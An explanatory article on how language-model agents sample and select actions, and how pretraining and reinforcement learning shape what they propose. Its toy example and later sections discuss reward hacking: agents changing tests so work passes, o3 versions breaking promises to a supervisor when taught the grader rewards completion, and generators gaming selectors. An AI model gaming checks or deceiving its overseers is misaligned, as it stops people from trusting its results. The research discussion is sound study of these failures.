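# Language-model agents that sample candidate actions and select among them

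## How a language model becomes an agent that chooses actions

A language-model agent is a computer program that uses a language model to choose actions and then carries them out. Coding assistants are the most familiar kind. When a user asks for a bug fix, the program reads files, edits them and runs the tests, and the language model chooses each step. The model only produces text, so an ordinary program called the scaffold sends it a prompt, looks for an instruction in the reply, executes that instruction and puts the result into the next prompt.

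Some agents use the model to generate one next step and then take it. Others generate several and use a rule or a second model to choose one. Either way, the agent can usually take only a step that the model has generated, so the probabilities the model assigns to text largely determine what the agent will do.

### Probabilities of tokens and of texts

A language model reads and writes in tokens, which Sharon (2026), in *Tree of Thoughts as a Classical Heuristic Search Problem*, describes as typically subword units. A token may be a word, a fragment of a word or a punctuation mark. The full list of tokens is the model's vocabulary, which has 201,088 entries for both models in OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). Given a text, the model assigns each token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. Settings such as temperature sharpen or flatten these probabilities.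 A program then draws a token according to them, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text.

The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each taken given everything before it. For a prompt x and a reply y of m tokens:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(yₘ | x, y₁, …, yₘ₋₁)

Suppose the model has just written "cat", the Unix command that prints a file. If it gives probability 0.7 to "main" as the next token, and then 0.9 to ".py", it will write "main.py" with probability 0.63.

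The probability of a text is the product of its token probabilities, so it falls quickly with length. Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, measured the token probabilities of gpt-oss-120b on scientific tasks. The mean log-probability per token was about −0.2 in the domains where the model was more confident and −0.27 where it was less confident, or typical token probabilities of roughly 0.82 and 0.76. At 0.82 per token, a particular ten-token text has a probability of about 0.14, and a particular hundred-token text about two in a billion. Almost every exact text of useful length is therefore unlikely, even from a confident model. A kind of text can still be likely because it includes many exact texts, and an action is a kind of text in this sense.

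The model first gets its probabilities from pretraining, in which it learns to predict mostly human-written text. Its text prior is what it has learned by the end of pretraining, and later training shifts that prior.

### From a text to an action

Chattopadhayay and Halder (2026), in *Belief-State Engine*, set out precisely how text turns into action. One function writes out everything that has happened so far as a prompt. The model then defines a distribution over possible replies to that prompt. Finally a parser reads the reply and extracts an action from it, or returns "no action" if the reply is malformed. Writing h for what has happened so far, the probability of an action a is

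π(a | h) = the total probability of all replies that the parser reads as a.

Differently worded replies can lead to the same action. One reply might begin "I'll look at the file first" and another "Let me see what the function does", and both might end with the command `cat main.py`. Thousands of other wordings end the same way. Each has a negligible probability, but their probabilities may add up to 0.3. An agent's wording can therefore vary a lot from run to run while its actions stay fairly predictable.

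The parser can be very simple. In *Building a minimal AI agent from scratch*, Lieret, Jimenez and colleagues build a working agent in about 60 lines of Python. They prompt the model to put its command inside a marked block, and the program extracts the command by pattern matching and runs it on the computer's command line. In a more robust version, if a reply doesn't contain exactly one such block, the program returns an error message showing the correct format, and the model tries again. The research agent *mini-swe-agent* has the same design, with a core of about 100 lines and the command line as its only tool. It solves more than 74% of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues.

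Commercial scaffolds are longer but run the same cycle. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes it for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The model outputs either a final message to the user or a request for a tool call, such as running `cat README.md`. The scaffold runs each requested call, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again, until the model outputs a final message.

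Ríos-García and colleagues tried to separate the model's effect on an agent's behaviour from the scaffold's, using three models and two scaffolds in more than 25,000 runs across eight scientific domains. In the statistical model they fitted to the results, the language models' reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variance in success, and the choice of scaffold for 1.5%. This is a good reason to examine the model's own probabilities closely. It is weaker evidence about scaffolds in general, because both scaffolds were simple loops that act on the model's reply. Neither sampled several candidate actions and selected among them, so the 1.5% doesn't estimate how much selection would add. The models tested (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and gpt-oss-120b) are also well behind the current ones.

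### The terms

The *history* is the sequence of actions the agent has taken and what the environment returned after each one, up to the present step. An *action* is whatever the parser extracts and the scaffold can execute. *Latent Action Reparameterization for Efficient Agent Inference* (2026) uses a broader definition that includes every generated token that affects later steps, even written reasoning, which suits its aim of making token generation more efficient. The narrower definition is more useful for describing what an agent does to the world, because reasoning changes nothing on the machine until the parser finds a command in it.

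A *trajectory* is the complete sequence of actions and results in one attempt at a task. In *EnvRL* (2026), an attempt ends when the task is complete or the agent reaches a step limit. In *mini-swe-agent*, the trajectory is identical to the messages that the model receives, because each step appends to them. Bolin explains that Codex, by contrast, replaces a conversation with a condensed version once it passes a certain length, and the model then works from that version instead of the full trajectory.

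*Plan* has a strict meaning in classical planning, the branch of AI that began in the 1970s with a system called STRIPS. *Novelty-based Tree-of-Thought Search for LLM Reasoning and Planning* (2026) defines such a plan as a sequence of admissible actions that leads from the initial state to a goal state. With language models, the word is used more loosely for any course of action towards the goal, whether it has one step or many, and whether the model writes it out in advance or an observer can see it only in the steps the agent takes.

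The *generator* is the model together with its prompt and sampling settings. Its *proposal distribution* is the probability with which it produces each possible action or plan in a given situation. For single actions, this is the π defined above. For a sequence, it is the product of the probabilities of the steps and of the environment's responses. If each of ten steps has a probability of 0.9 and the environment is deterministic, the agent follows that exact sequence about 35% of the time.

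The "situation" must include the wording of the prompt. Chattopadhayay and Halder point out that two histories can support the same conclusions about the world but produce different proposal distributions, because the model receives them as texts that differ in order, formatting or length. Reformatting an agent's log can therefore change its generator unintentionally.

A *candidate* is an action or plan that the generator produces and the agent may or may not execute. The *selector* is the model or rule that chooses among candidates, often by scoring each one. Many papers call it a "verifier".

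### A toy agent with five plans

Suppose an agent has to make a program pass its tests. At the first step, its generator proposes one of five plans.

| Plan | What the agent would do | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| A | Fix the bug | 0.60 |
| B | Read more code | 0.30 |
| C | Rewrite the module | 0.08 |
| D | Report that the test is wrong | 0.019 |
| E | Change the test instead of the program | 0.001 |

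The numbers are invented. In a thousand independent draws, about 600 would be A, 300 B, 80 C, 19 D and one E. Each letter stands for a large group of texts, and its probability is the sum of theirs. The example ignores malformed replies. The probabilities also apply to only one history, because the prompt changes after the agent reads more code, and the probabilities may change with it.

### Four sets of plans

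It is easy to speak loosely of the plans an agent "considers". At least four different sets could answer to that description.

The widest set contains the plans that the generator could produce with appreciable probability. Nearly every plan that can be put into words has some probability above zero, so it is natural to define "appreciable" relative to the number of draws. In ten draws, the toy agent will very probably propose both A and B, and will almost certainly not propose E. In ten thousand draws, it is close to certain to propose E.

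The next set contains the plans the model actually generates on a given occasion. If the scaffold draws three candidates and gets A, A and B, the set is A and B. It excludes plan C, which the model could have generated but didn't. A plan that the model mentions in its reasoning and then drops probably doesn't belong in the set either, because no outside selector receives it.

The selector may score fewer plans than the model generated, for instance if the scaffold first discards duplicates or replies that name a forbidden command. The agent then executes the selected plans, often just one.

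The separation between generator and selector matters when judging an agent from its record. An agent may never have edited a test because its generator has never proposed it, or because the generator proposes it regularly and the selector always scores it low. The execution logs look the same in both cases, but if an engineer replaces the selector, only the second agent is likely to start editing tests.

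Four common designs differ in which candidates they generate, score and execute. A single-sample loop generates one candidate at each step and executes it without scoring. Best-of-n generates n candidates, scores them all and executes the highest-scoring one. Tree of Thoughts, introduced in *Tree of Thoughts* (2023), generates several short continuations at a time, scores the partial plans and extends only the promising ones, so it discards many plans before completing them. *Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents* (Liu, Arumugam and colleagues, 2026) lists four steps in Monte Carlo tree search: select a promising partial plan, expand it, simulate it to an end and pass the result back to every earlier point on its path. The search may therefore generate and score many plans for each action it executes.

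In all four designs, everything downstream works on what the generator supplied.

### Planners that enumerate every legal move

Older planning programs, by contrast, require someone to first write down every kind of move as an operator, with the conditions under which it applies and the changes it makes. *The Fast Downward Planning System* (Helmert, 2011) gives the example of a parcel delivery problem with two parcels, three cars and a truck. Loading parcel 1 into car 1 at location A requires both to be at A. Afterwards the parcel is in the car and no longer at A. At the start, no vehicle is at the same location as a parcel, so the only legal moves are drives.

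From each position it expands, the planner adds all the legal successors to a list of positions still to explore. A heuristic estimates the distance to the goal, and Fast Downward keeps a second list for "preferred" successors, which it explores much earlier on average. All the successors stay on the main list, so those that aren't preferred are delayed but not removed. The one exception is a position from which the heuristic estimates that the goal is unreachable, which the planner treats as a dead end. Helmert reports that positions are rarely treated as dead ends by mistake, and if every remaining position appears to be one, the planner runs a sound check before giving up.

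Suppose someone wrote the toy agent's task in this form, with an operator for editing any file and "the tests pass" as the goal. Changing the test would then be as legal a first move as fixing the bug, even though programmers seldom do it. If it were the shortest route to the goal, a planner built to find shortest plans would return it. The language-model agent starts with only a one-in-a-thousand chance of sampling the same plan. However, it can also miss the best available move on every draw, whereas a classical planner with enough time will consider every legal move that its operators describe.

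A language model cannot list all its options as the planner does. Sharon puts the number of possible next steps at roughly the vocabulary size raised to the power of the step's length in tokens. With a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens and a ten-token step, that is about 10⁵³, nearly all of it gibberish. Language-model search methods therefore generate a small sample of next steps at each point, and a second visit to the same point can yield a different sample. According to Sharon, the mechanism that proposes these steps implicitly determines which regions of the space the search explores.

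*EnvRL* notes that in many text-based environments, the agent typically picks its command from a list of admissible ones that the environment supplies. *Bayesian Language Decision* (2026) gives the model the complete list of actions, and its baseline agent executes the one the model rates most probable. An agent with a command line has no such list, so the model must write its own commands. The designer can check each proposed command against a set of permitted commands or a simulator and reject the ones that fail, but this filter cannot add a good command that the model did not propose.

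## Running the basic loop: one thought, one action, one result

The single-sample loop generates one candidate action at each step and executes it. Its usual form comes from *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), whose name combines "reasoning" and "acting". In ReAct, the model can write a *thought* as well as an action. A thought is free text that the scaffold adds to the history without executing anything.

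A ReAct agent chooses from A ∪ L, where A is the set of actions the environment accepts and L is the set of all texts. An element of A goes to the environment, which returns a result, or *observation*. An element of L is only added to the history, but it can affect the next action because the model generates that action from the history.

### A short trace

ALFWorld is a text game set in a simulated household. In one game that Yao and colleagues print in full, the agent has to put a clean knife on a countertop. It takes 16 actions, condensed here:

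| Actions | Thought beforehand | Action | Observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Find a knife, clean it at the sink, put it on a countertop. Check the likely places one by one. | go to cabinet 1 | A bowl |
| 2–10 | None | go to nine more places | No knife in sight |
| 11 | None | go to countertop 2 | A knife, among other things |
| 12 | Found a knife. Next, take it. | take knife 1 | The agent has the knife |
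| 13–14 | Next, go to the sink and clean it. | go to sinkbasin 1, then clean knife 1 | The knife is clean |
| 15–16 | Next, put it on countertop 1. | go to countertop 1, then put knife 1 there | Task complete |

The agent adds each observation to the history before the next step. In ALFWorld, the model decides when to write a thought, but for question answering, Yao and colleagues used prompts with a thought before almost every action.

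Nothing outside the model compares one action with another. If the toy agent from the previous section samples plan E, which is to change the test, the scaffold executes it. The 2022 experiments removed the randomness by using greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at each step. A greedy toy agent would probably always choose plan A, although taking the most probable tokens doesn't always produce the most probable action.

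A thought splits the choice of action into two draws. Writing z for the thought and h for the history, the probability of an action a is a sum over all possible thoughts:

π(a | h) = Σ p(z | h) × p(a | h, z)

Suppose 2% of the toy agent's thoughts conclude that the test is wrong, and that the agent follows plan D, reporting that the test is wrong, after 90% of those thoughts and 0.1% of the others. The overall probability of plan D is then 0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.001, or about 0.019, as in the original table. It rises to 0.9 once the agent has written a thought concluding that the test is wrong, so much of the selection in a single-candidate loop happens while the model is writing the thought.

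### Results in 2022

Yao and colleagues tested the loop with PaLM-540B, a Google model, and a prompt containing a few worked examples. It succeeded in 71% of 134 unseen ALFWorld games, compared with 45% when they removed the thoughts from the same examples. Both figures are the best of six sets of prompts. The loop's worst set still reached 48%, higher than the best set without thoughts. Its average was 57%, which is a fairer estimate of what one prompt would achieve. On WebShop, a simulated online shop with 1.18 million products, the loop succeeded on 40.0% of 500 shopping instructions, compared with 30.1% without thoughts. Human experts succeeded on 59.6%.

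The explanation for these gains is disputed. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributes the performance on ALFWorld to how closely the worked examples resemble the test tasks, and reports that small changes to the examples, such as substituting synonyms, could reduce it. Similarity alone can't explain the gap between 71% and 45%, because both kinds of prompt used the same examples. But the critique is a good reason not to treat the 2022 results as proof that interleaved thoughts give a model a general ability to plan.

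### The same loop with current models

Current models need far less help from the prompt. SWE-bench compares models by running them all in mini-SWE-agent, which it describes as "just a simple ReAct agent loop". According to SWE-bench's news list, this scaffold reached 65% on SWE-bench Verified in July 2025. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) reports that by September 2026, Claude Opus 5 had solved 97.0% of the benchmark's 500 tasks with the same scaffold, averaging $1.29 and just under ten minutes per task. Vals AI has since stopped running the benchmark on new models because scores are so close to the ceiling.

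In the same scaffold, GPT-5 solved 69.0% and gpt-oss-120b 33.6%. Almost all of the difference must come from the models, since the loop hardly changed. Vals AI also lists a few commercial scaffolds, which did no better. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 88.6% in the minimal loop and 85.8% in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. But the Claude Code runs cost about a third as much, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

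The scaffold does very little at each step. According to the project's description on PyPI, it starts every command in a new process, so changing directory in one command doesn't affect the next. It returns failures to the model as observations, like any other result. In the configuration that *ProgramBench* (2026) used, it stops any command still running after three minutes and returns an error message, and the model can then try something else.

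"One thought, one action" is a slight simplification. In the version that *Writing Bug Reports for Software Repair Agents* (2026) tested, the model could follow a thought with several commands. The scaffold ran all of them, so together they formed one candidate rather than alternatives to choose between.

*Harness Engineering* (2026), which examined the source code of eleven coding agents, found that production systems differ from the minimal one mainly in safety, error recovery, cost control and extensibility. OpenHands, a larger coding agent, uses the same single-step loop but can check whether a proposed action is safe before executing it. This check can stop a bad action, but it can't select a better one because the loop proposes only one action at a time.

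### Alternatives inside a thought

The model can still weigh options in a single-candidate loop by writing about them in a thought. In one of Yao and colleagues' WebShop examples, the customer wants a sixteen-pack of apple cinnamon banana chips. The agent without thoughts clicks the first search result, a strawberry banana product, and buys it. The ReAct agent writes a thought in which it notes a problem with each of three results and decides to check the third one first. It finds that this product comes in apple cinnamon and buys it.

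The two rejected products never became candidates, so a selector that scores actions could not have reversed their rejection, even if it was mistaken.

An agent may mention a plan in its thoughts much more often than it proposes that plan as an action. Suppose 2% of the toy agent's thoughts mention changing the test, and the agent does so after one in twenty of those. Plan E still has a probability of 0.001 as an action, but a person who reads the thoughts will see it twenty times as often as one who reads only the commands.

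A thought also doesn't always match the action that follows it. Just before buying, the shopping agent wrote that the pack of six seemed good to buy. It then selected the pack of sixteen, which was what the customer had asked for.

### Backtracking within one long sample

Reasoning models, which are trained to write out long reasoning before they answer, take this much further. *The Shape of Overthinking* (2026) analyses 6,000 reasoning traces by Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on competition mathematics problems. It defines a backtrack as a local reconsideration, such as redoing a derivation, retracting a tentative conclusion or switching to another approach. In some traces the model makes an isolated repair and continues, while in others it backtracks repeatedly, with the backtracks clustered late in the trace. The paper treats the late clusters as more worrying.

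*On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (2026) suggests that when a model revisits its answer in such a trace, it is mostly checking that answer rather than searching over different ones, at least for questions with short answers. The paper counted the points at which a model stated an answer and could plausibly have stopped. Across several models and five sets of mathematics, science and general-knowledge questions, there were about eight such points per trace, yet around 87% of the time the model gave only one distinct answer. Models may still have compared different methods on the way to the same answer, which this count wouldn't detect.

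Some models compare possible answers without writing them down, so a transcript would not show the alternatives. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) studied a 3.5-billion-parameter model that repeats part of its internal computation instead of writing out its reasoning. The paper tracked the probabilities of the possible answers during this computation and found that the model settled on a front-runner and then abandoned it in 32% of cases.

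Searching within one sample differs from drawing several samples because each part of a sample depends on what the model wrote earlier in it. Even the first word can matter. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) studied models trained on a mixture of direct and backtracking solutions. Traces that began with "Okay" or "Alright" consistently backtracked, verified more, and scored better on mathematics. Traces that began with "Let" or "To" could develop very differently on the same question.

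### How the loop gets stuck

The same dependence on earlier text causes the loop's most recognisable failure, which is repetition. In the knife game, the agent without thoughts picks up the knife and tries to clean it without going to the sink. The game reports that nothing happens. The agent visits another countertop, tries to take a second knife, returns, and tries to clean the first one again, still without going to the sink. It repeats this cycle until the trace ends. Thoughts don't always prevent this. Yao and colleagues also saw ReAct repeat earlier thoughts and actions, and suspected that greedy decoding was partly to blame.

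Each failed command adds to the history another example of the agent issuing that command. Wan, Cao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* that models imitate their own earlier replies as if these were worked examples. They tested this by shortening the history. Across eight environments, Qwen3-8B without reasoning averaged 54.4 with the full history, 64.9 with only the last six rounds, and 68.9 when the scaffold periodically cleared all but the latest round. But GPT-4o-mini did better on ALFWorld with the full history (62.0) than with six rounds (52.5). All the models they tested in these environments were small.

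Long tasks would be hard even if an agent's errors were independent. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time, and cannot recover from a mistake, has about a 50% chance of completing 69 steps without an error. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) showed that accuracy per step can also fall as a task goes on. They gave models a list of words with a number for each, then one word per turn, and asked for a running total. Qwen3-32B was nearly perfect on the first turn, but its chance of a flawless run fell below 50% within 15 turns.

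To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with histories containing a chosen share of errors. They counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100, an effect the researchers call *self-conditioning*. Larger models were much more accurate with long, error-free histories, but they too became less accurate as the share of errors rose.

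Reasoning removed the effect in this experiment. With reasoning switched on, Qwen3 models were as accurate at turn 100 after a history of only wrong answers as after one with no errors. This might be because their reinforcement learning rewards success instead of likely continuations, or because the scaffold deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model works out each turn afresh. With the same number of tokens, majority voting among parallel samples helped Gemma3 12B much less than writing out the steps did.

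It is less clear how often self-conditioning derails real agents. Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks and judged that about 20% on GAIA, 33% on WebShop and 48% on ALFWorld resembled self-conditioning. These estimates are rough, since an agent may also repeat a mistake because it can't generate a better action. Sampling several candidates per turn gives an agent more chances to escape a loop, but only if the candidates differ, and they often don't.

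### Many ideas, one mechanism

An agent can also get stuck while appearing to try many things. In *Beyond One Path*, Park, Baek and colleagues (2026) built ten text-based puzzles with 56 solution paths in total. Paths at the same stage of a puzzle each relied on a different mechanism. An agent had four attempts at each puzzle and could not reuse a path that had already worked. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best of eight models run in a ReAct-style loop, found 30 of the 56 paths (53.6%). Four graduate students under the same rules averaged 79.9%.

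The traces suggest why. In one puzzle, where a rusted gate blocks the way, Claude's thoughts mention detergent, a metal pipe, a coin and a rolling basket, but every idea is a way to lubricate or lever the gate, and so is every action that follows. GPT-5.4's search was narrower. After finding a clue to the code for a safe, it entered one variation after another, and its trace never raises the possibility that the clue belonged to something else.

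Park and colleagues think the problem is that the model generates ideas and chooses among them under the same conditions. With the goal and all the recent failures in the prompt, it discards unusual options before proposing them. In their method, after repeated failures on one object, the model first lists two to four possible actions without regard to the goal or the failures, then selects one considering both. This raised Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 41 paths and GPT-5.4 from 27 to 38. Their pseudocode runs both phases in a single model call, so it is unclear how completely the goal is hidden during the first.

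Part of the gain came from better record-keeping. When Park and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 only an organised list of what had failed on each object, it found 33 paths. Separating generation from selection accounted for the other five paths.

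## Choosing the generator: what training makes a model likely to propose

After pretraining, developers usually fine-tune the models in today's agents to follow instructions, train them towards replies that people prefer, and then train them on tasks that a program can check. Each stage changes the proposal distribution, so two models pretrained on much the same human text may propose quite different actions.

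### What each stage of training aims at

In pretraining, a model is trained to match the frequencies in a body of text. If a bug is fixed next in 60% of the relevant passages, a well-trained model gives the fix a probability of about 0.6, whether or not it is the best action. The text prior is human-like in this sense, but it blends many writers and may not resemble any one of them.

A model with only this training may continue a bug report with a second bug report, because bug reports often appear together in the text it learned from. *Instruction tuning*, a form of supervised fine-tuning, corrects this by training the model further on pairs of requests and good replies. The model then becomes more likely to produce replies that carry out the request. It is still learning to imitate, but from a much smaller and more selective set of examples, which another model or an ordinary program may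 have written.

In *preference training*, people, or a model used in their place, compare replies, and training raises the probability of the kind they favour. This moves further from imitation, because people often prefer replies they would not write themselves. A programmer who has fixed a bug might report only "done" but still prefer an assistant that explains the fix.

In *reinforcement learning* (RL) on checkable tasks, the model attempts a task several times, a program such as a test suite scores the attempts, and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely. A common method, GRPO, compares each attempt's score with the scores of other attempts at the same task, so if every attempt fails, the scores give no indication of which to make more likely. Nothing in this procedure favours actions that a person would take, except any penalty the developers add for drifting from the starting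 model.

In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) trained small language models from scratch on games played in a puzzle world by an artificial player whose reasoning they knew exactly. The models hedged between options as the player had. RL then turned the hedging into firm decisions, in whichever direction the reward favoured. Different rewards can therefore turn the same text prior into opposite habits, so "human-like" is a fair description of the prior but a doubtful one of the finished model.

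### How a reward changes the odds of each plan

Suppose the toy agent is trained with a reward for passing the tests, and only plan A (fix the bug) and plan E (change the test) lead to a pass. One round of training might multiply the probabilities of A and E by 1.2 and those of the other plans by about 0.7, since the total must stay at 1. If training continues until every attempt passes, A's probability ends at about 0.998 and E's at 0.0017. The agent no longer proposes plan D (report that the test is wrong), although D is the right response when the test is wrong. If bug fixes sometimes fail while an edited test always passes, E earns more reward on average than A, and enough training could make E the usual plan.

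Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, give a general formula for such changes. Let s measure some trait of a reply, for example 1 if it edits a test and 0 if it doesn't. Let ω be the reply's probability after an update divided by its probability before. For any trait that depends only on the prompt and the reply, the change in its average level is

ΔT = Cov(ω, s)

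where the covariance is over replies from the model before the update. For test editing in the toy agent's first round, it is 0.0012 − 0.001 = 0.0002. The formula is a special case of the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how natural selection changes a population. A trait becomes more common if it tends to occur in replies that training makes likelier, even if the reward ignores the trait itself. Soubki and colleagues call this *trait hitchhiking*.

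The formula was first tested on an artificial model with 512 prompts and 16 possible actions for each. The reward depended only on an action's quality, but the trait rose whenever it was positively correlated with quality and fell whenever the correlation was negative. If no action had the trait, its level could not change. In the second test, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small language model, was trained on multiple-choice arithmetic with a suggested answer in each prompt, and only correct answers were rewarded. The formula's estimates closely matched the measured change in how far a wrong suggestion could sway the model.

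The formula is true by definition, so the close match shows only that a sample of replies is enough to estimate it. Calculating it also requires the model's probabilities after the update, so it explains a change in behaviour instead of forecasting it. But it gives developers something to monitor at each step of training, such as the share of attempts that edit a test.

### Does reinforcement learning add new solutions?

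RL might only shift probability among replies that the model already produces, without adding new solutions. Yue and colleagues (2025) argued for roughly this view in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared models before and after RL on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, using pass@k, the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in k attempts. The RL-trained models did better at small k, including k = 1, but the base models overtook them at large k.

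An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a base model has a 10% chance of solving each of 100 problems on any attempt. After RL, the model solves 60 of them every time and the other 40 never. RL has raised pass@1 from 10% to 60%. With more attempts, the RL model's pass@k stays at 60%, while the base model's rises to 61% at nine attempts and 99% at 44.

Yue and colleagues also found that the base models could already generate the reasoning paths that the RL-trained models used, and concluded that the base model sets the limit of what this training can achieve. They found that *distillation*, which trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one, can add new reasoning patterns.

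One objection to pass@k is that lucky guesses can raise the score when k is large. A model that guesses at random among a thousand possible answers has a 63% chance of hitting the right one at least once in a thousand attempts. This matters much more for mathematics problems with short numerical answers than for programs that have to pass a thorough set of tests.

A deeper objection concerns the word "new", since the base model would eventually produce almost any solution given unlimited attempts. Suppose a solution needs five unusual steps, each with a probability of 0.1. The base model produces the full solution about once in 100,000 attempts, which for most purposes is never. If RL on easier problems first raises the probability of each step to 0.5, the full solution appears about once in 32 attempts, and further RL can reinforce it directly. It would be odd to say that this training had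 added nothing. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) likewise argues that RL with a curriculum, a planned sequence of tasks, can take a model beyond its base.

Work from 2026 supports parts of both positions. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues found that when the right action is rare, a training run learns it either everywhere or not at all. Before training began, they could predict which runs would succeed by estimating how many groups would contain a winning attempt that used the action. A run with an estimate of about 35 had even odds of success. If that figure applied to the toy agent and changing the test always succeeded, training in groups of eight attempts would need about 4,400 groups, or 35,000 attempts, for an even chance of learning plan E. The figure of 35 comes from models with at most 85 million parameters and changes with the training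 settings, so it is only a rough guide to larger models.

Models seem to learn less from short reinforcement learning (RL) runs than you would expect from their scores. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports that short RL runs greatly increased both accuracy under strict scoring on two sets of mathematics problems and the use of the required answer tags. Accuracy under lenient scoring rose only modestly, so much of the improvement was in making answers easy to extract. That is still useful in an agent, because its parser can't use a malformed reply, but it doesn't give the agent better plans to choose from.

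Models can sometimes improve even when the rewards are random, and *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) investigates why. It reports that two checkpoints of the same 7-billion-parameter model responded differently to training on the same attempts with the same random rewards. The effects of RL therefore depend partly on the starting model, and a recipe that worked on one model may not work on another.

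Longer training may have different effects. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, describes an early stage of RL in which training mostly samples tokens that the model has already explored, and a later stage in which reasoning ability emerges. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a production run of more than 100 million attempts over four weeks, with scores still rising as computing power increased. Rising scores don't show whether training adds new abilities, since concentrating probability on known solutions raises scores too. But a habit, good or bad, that occurs once in a million attempts would turn up about a hundred times in a run of that size.

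On balance, the evidence suggests that RL starts from what the model already produces, and that this range widens as runs get larger. It is still unclear whether long runs regularly build solutions that the base model would never produce in any practical number of attempts. When choosing a generator, the number of candidates drawn matters more than resolving that question. In the invented example, the RL-trained model is much better for a loop that draws one candidate. The two models are about equal at nine draws, and with more draws the base model becomes much better, provided the selector can recognise a correct solution.

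### Losing more variety than accuracy requires

Some loss of variety is unavoidable as a model becomes more accurate, because a model that stops making bad moves has fewer moves left. Sha, Tan and Simchi-Levi (2026), in *When Reasoning Narrows the Move*, calculated how much loss is unavoidable in ordinary tic-tac-toe and three variants, where a program can find every optimal move. They measured variety as entropy, which is 0 bits for a player that always makes the same move and 1 bit for one that chooses evenly between two.

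In a position with n legal moves, k of them optimal, a player who picks an optimal move with probability p can have an entropy of at most

h₂(p) + p log₂ k + (1 − p) log₂(n − k)

Here h₂(p) is the entropy of a yes-or-no choice with probability p. With six legal moves, three of them optimal, a player who picks an optimal move 90% of the time can have up to 2.05 bits of entropy. A perfect player can still have 1.58 bits by choosing evenly among the three optimal moves. A player that always makes the same optimal move is just as accurate but has zero entropy.

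Sha and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on one optimal move per position, then sampled eight moves from it in each of 200 positions per game. Accuracy rose, especially in positions from the training data, but the variety of moves fell far below the ceiling. Most of this drop came in the first few passes through the data, before the model was accurate. Entropy estimates from eight samples are slightly too low, but not by enough to explain values near zero.

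When the training data included all the optimal moves in each position, the model kept much more of its variety. Its accuracy was competitive if it also wrote out its reasoning, and often lower if it didn't. *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization* (2026) similarly found that, after the same RL, models generalised better if their fine-tuning examples had been more diverse.

Reasoning before the move narrowed the model's choice even without fine-tuning. Across the base and fine-tuned models, reasoning lowered entropy in 21 of 24 comparisons, and in the other three the model was already almost deterministic. It substantially improved the base model's accuracy only in ordinary tic-tac-toe. Sha and colleagues suggest that a model starts with a weak preference for one move and that each sentence of reasoning strengthens it, even when several moves are equally good.

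These results come from small games and mainly one small model, so the size of the effect may not carry over to a coding agent, though the cause probably does. Many bugs have several good fixes, and training data that shows only one fix per bug does nothing to keep the others likely. Extra samples from such a model will mostly repeat the same fix.

### Training towards the grader

RL can also make a model's proposals depend on what it has learned about how its work is scored. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested this on versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in an RL run without safety training. They fine-tuned two copies of each version on synthetic documents with opposite claims. In one set, the grader rewarded completing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership valued honesty. The other set reversed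 these preferences.

Both copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. With an early version of o3, the copy that had learned that the grader rewards completion broke the promise 40% of the time, and the other copy 24%. With a late version, the gap was wider, at 87% and 9%.

The researchers found a similar trend in code style. On average across 14 coding evaluations, later versions followed the grader's supposed preferences more closely, even on matters as trivial as the use of double quotes. The results changed comparatively little during training when the documents put two authorities other than the grader in conflict, so it is unlikely that later versions had simply become better at absorbing the documents.

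The finding did not replicate in Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after RL (vigji, 2026, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*). The o3 versions lacked the safety training that a released model would normally have. However, Højmark and colleagues found that a version of gpt-oss-120b trained to cheat on tests shifted towards the grader by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the ordinary model.

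*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, 2026) sets out a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common during RL. *Physics of RL* offers a possible explanation for why training would favour attention to the grader over some simpler habit, the hypothesis that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. In its toy model, enough variety lets reward-seeking win even from a very low starting probability. If training covers a thousand kinds of task and each has its own shortcut, each shortcut earns reward in a thousandth of the training, while working out what the grader rewards can earn it everywhere.

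Varied training tasks make a model more generally useful, so developers can't easily avoid this pressure by narrowing the training. The pressure also affects how an engineer should write prompts. If the prompt describes how the selector will score candidates, a reward-seeking generator may tailor its candidates to that description, and the selector is then no longer an independent check.

### What to test before calling proposals human-like

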